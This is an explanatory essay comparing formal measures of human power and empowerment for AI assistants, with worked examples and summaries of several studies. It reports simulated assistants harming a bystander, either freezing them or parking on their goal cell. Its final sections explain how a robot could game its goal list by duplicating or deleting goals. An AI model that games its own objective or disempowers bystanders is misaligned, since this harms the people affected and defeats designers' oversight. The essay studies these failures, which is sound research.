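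Ruiz-Serra and colleagues caution that their set-up favours agreement, because every outcome is a goal and no action's effects are scrambled. If actions also influenced outcomes nobody wants, or if their effects were scrambled, the corresponding agreement could fall to zero. The set-up also excludes two of the disagreements described above. It has only one step, so nobody can be carried through a series of goals as the train passenger is, and it uses ζ = 1, so individual power gives no extra weight to reliability.

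### What each measure assumes about chance

Using K means assuming that being carried somewhere counts as much as choosing to go there, and that a half chance of reaching each of two goals is worth as much as certainty of reaching one. The second assumption is reasonable for an agent that will have exactly one goal, drawn with equal probability from the list, because its overall chance of success is the same in both cases. It is less reasonable for someone who has to make promises or plans that depend on the result. The pay-per-step version avoids the first assumption but keeps the second.

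POWER with independent uniform rewards implies that people should give up a chance of many more options to avoid being left with only one. This suits people who usually have an acceptable second choice, so it fits choosing a restaurant better than searching for a compatible organ donor.

To use empowerment as a measure of power, we must accept that an agent controls an outcome if the outcome reveals something about its action, even if chance decides the part the agent cares about. To use individual power at ζ = 2, we must accept that randomness can leave a person with less power than they would have with no choice at all. Someone who rejects this can set ζ closer to 1, which brings the score for k equally likely outcomes, (1 − ζ) log₂ k, closer to zero. But the advantage in score of sure drinks over coin tosses shrinks at the same rate. With ζ = 1 + ε, the gap between the two machines is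 exactly ε bits.

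## Which outcomes deserve to be counted

Every measure compared so far also depends on what the modeller treats as a separate outcome, even when the environment is deterministic. For example, an agent might be on a landing with two doors, each of which locks after the agent goes through. One door leads to a lobby with a kitchen, a library and a workshop, and the other leads to a lobby with four pits that differ only in colour. The agent can stay in the lobby it enters or move permanently into any room or pit beyond it. The table uses γ = 0.9 for every measure except POWER, which is calculated for a very far-sighted agent with independent uniform rewards.

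| Lobby | K(s) | One-step empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three useful rooms | 3.7 | 2 bits | 0.80 |
| Four coloured pits | 4.6 | 2.32 bits | 0.83 |
| The same pits, treated as one state | 1.9 | 1 bit | 0.67 |

All three measures rank the four coloured pits above the three useful rooms. Individual power does too if each state is a goal. With ζ = 2, it is 2.08 bits for the pits and 1.78 bits for the rooms.

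When rewards are independent, each extra state adds less to POWER than the one before, but the size of the gain depends on how many states the agent can already reach, not on how similar they are. An agent's reward for the red pit doesn't help predict its reward for the blue one, so the two pits count as being as different as the kitchen and the library. An agent that dislikes the red pit might still like one of the other three. Other distributions have the same effect as long as each state's reward is drawn independently, because the best of five draws is on average at least as good as the best of four. A far-sighted agent on the landing would choose the pits' door in 5 cases out of 9.

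Merging the pits into one state reverses the ranking, as the last row shows. Merging states also removes the attraction of Thorstad's Dreamland. If the 100 sheep-counting states become one, K inside Dreamland falls from 90.1 to 1, well below the hall's 4.51.

The observer could instead keep the pits separate and give each a quarter of the weight of a room. K for the pits' lobby is then 1 + 4 × ¼ × 0.9 = 1.9, the same as with merging. The two methods differ if the agent can't choose its pit. If a chute drops it into one at random, merging still adds 0.9 to K, because the agent is certain to reach a pit. Weighting adds only 0.225, because the agent has at most a one-in-four chance of reaching any particular colour. Merging is better for an agent that doesn't care about colour. Empowerment has no goals to weight, so the modeller would have to remove colour from what the agent senses.

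A less drastic remedy is to correlate the rewards. Let ρ be the probability that colour doesn't matter to the agent. If it doesn't, all four pits have the same reward, and otherwise their rewards are independent. POWER for the pits' lobby is then 5/6 − ρ/6. This is less than the rooms' 4/5 when ρ exceeds 0.2, so a modest suspicion that the pits are interchangeable is enough for the observer to rank the rooms first.

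Each remedy requires someone to judge that colour is unimportant. A photographer looking for a backdrop might disagree, and a person who only wants to leave the building could merge the kitchen, library and workshop as well. Merging also does not answer Sen's objection to counting bad options, because one pit still counts as much as one kitchen.

### Adding detail to the description

The modeller also decides how much detail to record. In the next example, an agent chooses once among four rooms and can leave the light on or off in the room it enters. A fly is equally likely to be in the left or right half of that room. The table shows what happens if the modeller records only the room, or the room and either the light or the fly's position. Each distinct outcome is a goal, and there is no discounting.

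| What the modeller records | Sum of best chances | Empowerment | Individual power, ζ = 2 | POWER, uniform rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room | 4 | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0.80 |
| Room and light | 8 | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0.89 |
| Room and fly | 4 | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0.71 |

The agent has the same abilities in every row. Recording the light raises all four scores because the agent controls it. Recording the fly leaves the sum and empowerment unchanged but lowers individual power by one bit, because the agent can now reach each of the eight outcomes with probability at most ½. Recording ten such random details would lower individual power to −8 bits. Recording the fly also lowers POWER, as it did for the coin-toss machine, because each room's value is now the average of two independent rewards.

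Ji and colleagues avoid this fall in their own reward model by increasing the variance of each reward as the number of states grows. In their example, two states each split in half, and every plan divides its time equally between the halves. If the variance of each reward stayed the same, the split would halve the variance of a plan's returns. Doubling the variance of each reward keeps the distribution of returns unchanged. This works for details like the fly, but if the agent can choose between the halves, splitting still gives it extra options.

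Details that change by themselves cause a different problem for K. If the modeller records whether a clock shows an odd or even minute, an agent can reach both versions of a room by waiting there. As γ approaches 1, K doubles, for the same reason that it includes ten stations for the passenger on the sealed train.

### A board of useless switches

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that empowerment can rank a useless assistant above a perfect one. In their example, a person in a hub has three steps and wants to enter one of four rooms. A board holds seven switches that do nothing except change position. The robot assistant can either make the switches work and block the doors, or open the doors and freeze the switches.

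With working switches, the person can flip any one of the seven, or none, at each step. That gives 8 choices per step and 8³ = 512 possible histories, so empowerment is log₂ 512 = 9 bits. With open doors, the person can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps, or never enter one. That gives 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. The board scores much higher, even though all four goals are unattainable with it and certain with the open doors.

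These figures use the version of empowerment that includes every state along the way, but counting only final states gives the same ranking. Three steps can produce 64 patterns of switches (6 bits), while the open doors lead to five locations (2.32 bits). In the original version, the board has higher empowerment over any number of steps if there are more switches than rooms, and the difference grows without limit as the number of switches or steps increases.

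A goal-based average avoids this result if each goal is to be in a particular room, whatever the switches show. With γ = 0.9, the sum of goal-reaching values is 0 with the board and 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 with the open doors. Defining goals by room leaves out the switches, just as merging the pits leaves out their colour.

If every state is a goal, the problem returns. A state now specifies the person's location and the positions of all seven switches. As with the vases, each switch multiplies K by 1 + γ. Without the three-step limit, K is therefore 1.9⁷ ≈ 89.4 with the board and 4.6 with the open doors. Even three switches would give a higher K than the four rooms.

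We could also treat each position of each switch as a goal, instead of each complete pattern. Assume that all the switches start off. The seven "off" goals already hold under either arrangement, so they contribute 7 to both sums. With the board, the "on" goals add 7 × 0.9 = 6.3, for a total of 13.3. With the open doors, the rooms add 3.6, for a total of 10.6. The board still has the higher total, but by a much smaller margin than before.

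Ruiz-Serra and colleagues argue that the example reflects a general fact, that people's goals are few and coarse compared with the number of possible states. Someone who wants a clean room doesn't care where each speck of dust is. The chance that a person might one day care about the switches would justify giving them some weight, but not letting 128 patterns of switches outweigh four rooms.

### When outcomes form a continuum

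Real positions, speeds and temperatures vary continuously, so there is no ready-made list of states to count. Ji and colleagues point out that hitting an exact point in a continuous space has probability zero. If an agent's movements have a smoothly distributed random error, V_g(s) is 0 for practically every single-point goal, and so is the average. If its movements are perfectly precise, it may reach infinitely many points, which makes the sum over goals infinite even where an average over area is finite.

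The usual solution is to divide the space into cells and treat each cell as a goal, but then someone has to choose the cell size. To see how much this matters, consider a robot on a floor 10 metres square. When it aims for a point, it ends up at a random spot in a half-metre square around that point. The table ignores delay and the effect of walls.

| Width of each cell | Number of cells | Best chance of reaching each | Sum of best chances | Individual power, ζ = 2 |
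|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 100 | 1 | 100 | 6.6 bits |
| 50 cm | 400 | 1 | 400 | 8.6 bits |
| 10 cm | 10,000 | 0.04 | 400 | 4 bits |
| 1 cm | 1,000,000 | 0.0004 | 400 | −2.6 bits |

Once the cells are smaller than the robot's error, dividing them further doesn't change the sum. But the average falls towards zero because the number of cells keeps rising, and individual power keeps falling because the robot reaches each smaller goal less reliably. The robot's precision therefore determines the sum's limit. Halving the error would raise that limit from 400 to 1,600, even if nobody cared about differences of less than half a metre in the robot's position.

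Empowerment also increases with precision that nobody needs. Ji and colleagues describe a world where an agent can move in one step to any of N points and then stays there. With a random deadline, its empowerment is γ log₂ N, because the agent's final position identifies its choice unless the deadline comes before it moves. But all N points can lie within a tiny distance ε of a single spot. If rewards change by at most 1 per metre, the expected rewards of any two choices then differ by at most 2γε.

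For example, with γ = 0.9 and a million points within a millimetre of the same spot, empowerment is 17.9 bits and K is 900,001, yet the best choice beats the worst by at most 0.0018. Adding more points raises both scores without limit but leaves this bound unchanged.

This doesn't contradict Ji and colleagues' proof that empowerment guarantees a minimum average reward. The proof assumes that each state's reward is independent, so neighbouring states can differ in reward as much as distant ones. Smooth rewards are correlated between nearby states, and this kind of correlation also made the coloured pits nearly interchangeable.

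Even with a finite number of states, the guarantee weakens if some rewards vary much less than others. Ji and colleagues show that it shrinks in proportion to the standard deviation of whichever combination of rewards varies least. They also show that the benefit itself can be zero, no matter how high the empowerment or the total variance of the rewards. For example, suppose an agent can choose among a thousand hotel rooms, and the reward depends only on the weather, which is the same in all of them. The reward may vary greatly from day to day, but the choice of room doesn't affect it.

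Rewards may also lie only in outcomes that empowerment ranks low. Suppose that only the three final states the agent reaches unreliably in Ji and colleagues' earlier example have rewards. An agent seeking empowerment still chooses the side with two certain final states, where it can get no reward. If only the outcomes that might matter are counted, the agent chooses the unreliable side instead, because its best chances of reaching those outcomes sum to 2.3 there and 0 on the other side.

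### Assistants that do not know the goal

Several designers of AI assistants have used the range of outcomes a person can reach as a stand-in for goals the assistant doesn't know. In *AvE* (2020), short for "assistance via empowerment", Du, Tiomkin and colleagues applied this to a simulated lunar lander that a pilot and an assistant controlled together. They added the pilot's empowerment to the assistant's reward, reasoning that a stable lander is easier for the pilot to steer. With simulated pilots, this led to more successful landings.

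Empowerment is hard to compute, so Du and Tiomkin's team used a substitute. According to *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, it was based on the variance of the final states that random actions would lead to. Variance reduces the problem of duplicates, since four pits side by side are hardly more spread out than one. But it can fall when options are added. If random actions lead equally often to either end of a 10-metre corridor, the variance of the final position is 25 square metres. If they lead equally often to eleven spots a metre apart along the corridor, including both ends, the variance is 10 square metres. Variance also depends on which features the designer includes and the units used to measure them. For landing a spacecraft, position and stability are sensible choices because the pilot cares about them.

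*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) trained assistants to maximise another agent's choices, which it estimated in several ways. In its three environments, this other agent, the leader, depended on help to succeed. The assistants had no access to the leader's reward, but the experimenters scored them by how much of it the leader earned. This directly tests whether a wider choice of outcomes helps the leader with a goal that the assistant doesn't know. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Vivek Myers and others that uses learned representations of future states to estimate how strongly a person's actions influence those states.

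Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that their switchboard result applies to such methods wherever a person can control more features of the world than they have goals about. Tests on small grids are unlikely to reveal this failure, because if position is almost the only thing a person can control and every goal is a position, the number of reachable states is close to the number of attainable goals.

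In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested what happens to a bystander whose outcomes the assistant doesn't count. They used five-by-five grids with walls and boxes. The user and the bystander each walked to a goal cell, and then a new goal appeared elsewhere. The assistant could clear or block their way by moving boxes. One assistant maximised the user's empowerment, measured over three steps, and another inferred the user's current goal and helped with that. The table shows how often each assistant left the bystander with less empowerment than an assistant acting at random would. Each row covers 100 randomly generated layouts.

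| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the two types was statistically significant only in the last two rows. The experimenters count any fall in a bystander's empowerment, however small, as disempowerment, so a rate near 50% doesn't show that bystanders lost empowerment on average. The 96% rate is much stronger evidence of harm. The experimenters suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal, so it froze the bystander.

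Counting many of the user's possible outcomes harmed the bystander less than concentrating on one goal, at least when the assistant was very capable. A layout in which the bystander started boxed into a corner suggests why. The user's goal never appeared in that corner, so the goal-inferring assistant had no reason to clear it. An assistant concerned with the user's control over future states had some reason to clear it, because the user might go there. In practice, this assistant also left the box in place, but the bystander's loss was less severe. Part of the loss measured in this layout was a failure to help, since an assistant moving boxes at random would sometimes have freed the bystander.

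Counting a broad range of outcomes could also cause harm. In one layout, an empowerment-maximising assistant could push boxes but not pull them. It pushed some towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. The goal-inferring assistant didn't do this.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues also added the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's objective, weighted equally with the user's. Among 106 layouts in which the original objective had disempowered the bystander, the new one raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached significantly fewer goals. The researchers note that there is no correct answer to whose empowerment should have priority, so choosing the weights is another value judgement.

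### Rules for choosing the goals

Heitzig and Potham place one condition on a person's set of possible goals, *coverage*, which requires every state to belong to at least one goal. The person has therefore always attained at least one possible goal, so individual power can't be negative. They describe coverage as a very weak form of neutrality between goals.

Different sets of goals can satisfy coverage and give different results for the switchboard. One set consists of the four rooms and the hub, regardless of how the switches are set. With γ = 0.9, ζ = 2 and no limit on steps, individual power is then 0 bits with the board and 2.08 bits with the open doors. Another set makes every combination of location and switch pattern a goal. Power is then still 2.08 bits with the open doors, but 5.99 bits with the board. A single goal that contains every state also satisfies coverage, and everyone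 then always has exactly 0 bits.

Heitzig and Potham's 2025 version instead required that every possible course of events fulfil at least one goal. For instance, the goals could divide up all the ways events might end. They rejected single states as goals because they are too specific for complex worlds and behave badly when someone refines the model. For example, recording the position of the fly in the room halves the number of goals that individual power effectively counts.

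The 2026 paper nevertheless considers making every state a goal, because a hand-picked set has problems too. Some goals may come in many more variations than others, or be much broader, and someone could manipulate the list. Using every state leaves nothing to pick beyond the model itself. It also simplifies the calculation in a world that branches like a tree, where there is only one route to each state. With certain moves, optimal behaviour and ζ = 1, Heitzig and Potham's formula reduces to

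K(s) = 1 + γ × Σ K(s′),

where the sum covers the states s′ that the agent can reach in one step. There is no need to handle each goal separately.

If different routes can lead to the same state, the formula counts routes instead of states. This gives extra credit for control over the order of events. In the earlier example of two buildings with red and blue corridors, K was 4.42 for both at γ = 0.9. Counting routes gives 4.42 for the building in which each corridor leads to one room, and 6.04 for the building in which both corridors lead to both rooms. But counting routes also treats two equally good ways of reaching the same place as two goals. In the five-state world, where the agent can walk back and forth forever, the total would be infinite. Heitzig and Potham avoid this by assuming that the world never returns to an earlier state.

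For their main approach, they hope to derive goals from what large language models have learned about human goals. This would require statistical information about people, but not data on any particular person's goals. They also suggest that a system could start with equal weights and adjust them as it learns about someone's goals. An observer could then reduce the weight of the switches after seeing that nobody uses them. The faster the system learned, the more it would resemble an ordinary assistant pursuing the person's inferred goals.

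All these methods are risky if the system that maximises the score can influence the list of goals. Heitzig and Potham warn that errors in training, the model's level of detail or the choice of goals could produce "convenient" but inaccurate goal sets. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, say that a robot maximising individual power can game the choice of goals. They examine this problem in a companion manuscript.

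The simplest way to game the choice of goals is to list the same achievement many times. If a person can get only tea, and tea is the only attainable goal on the list, individual power is 0 bits. Adding seven broader goals that tea also satisfies, such as "a hot drink" and "something with caffeine", raises it to 3 bits. The averaged goal-reaching value can also be inflated by removing goals. If a person can attain two goals out of ten with certainty and none of the others, the average is 0.2. Deleting the eight unattainable goals raises it to 1 but leaves individual power unchanged, because those goals contributed nothing to it.

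Goal revelation, or how much events show about a person's goal, is harder to inflate by adding goals to the list. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that it can't exceed the variety in the person's behaviour, so a hundred goals that lead to only two kinds of behaviour can reveal at most one bit. The eight tea goals would reveal nothing, since the person would pursue them all in the same way. But goal revelation can't replace a measure of attainment, as the example of scrambled controls showed.

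Designers could fix the list in advance and prevent the robot from changing it, but the robot would still exploit any imbalance in it. If the list contains eight goals that tea satisfies and one that medicine satisfies, a robot that can open either a tea stall or a pharmacy will open the tea stall.
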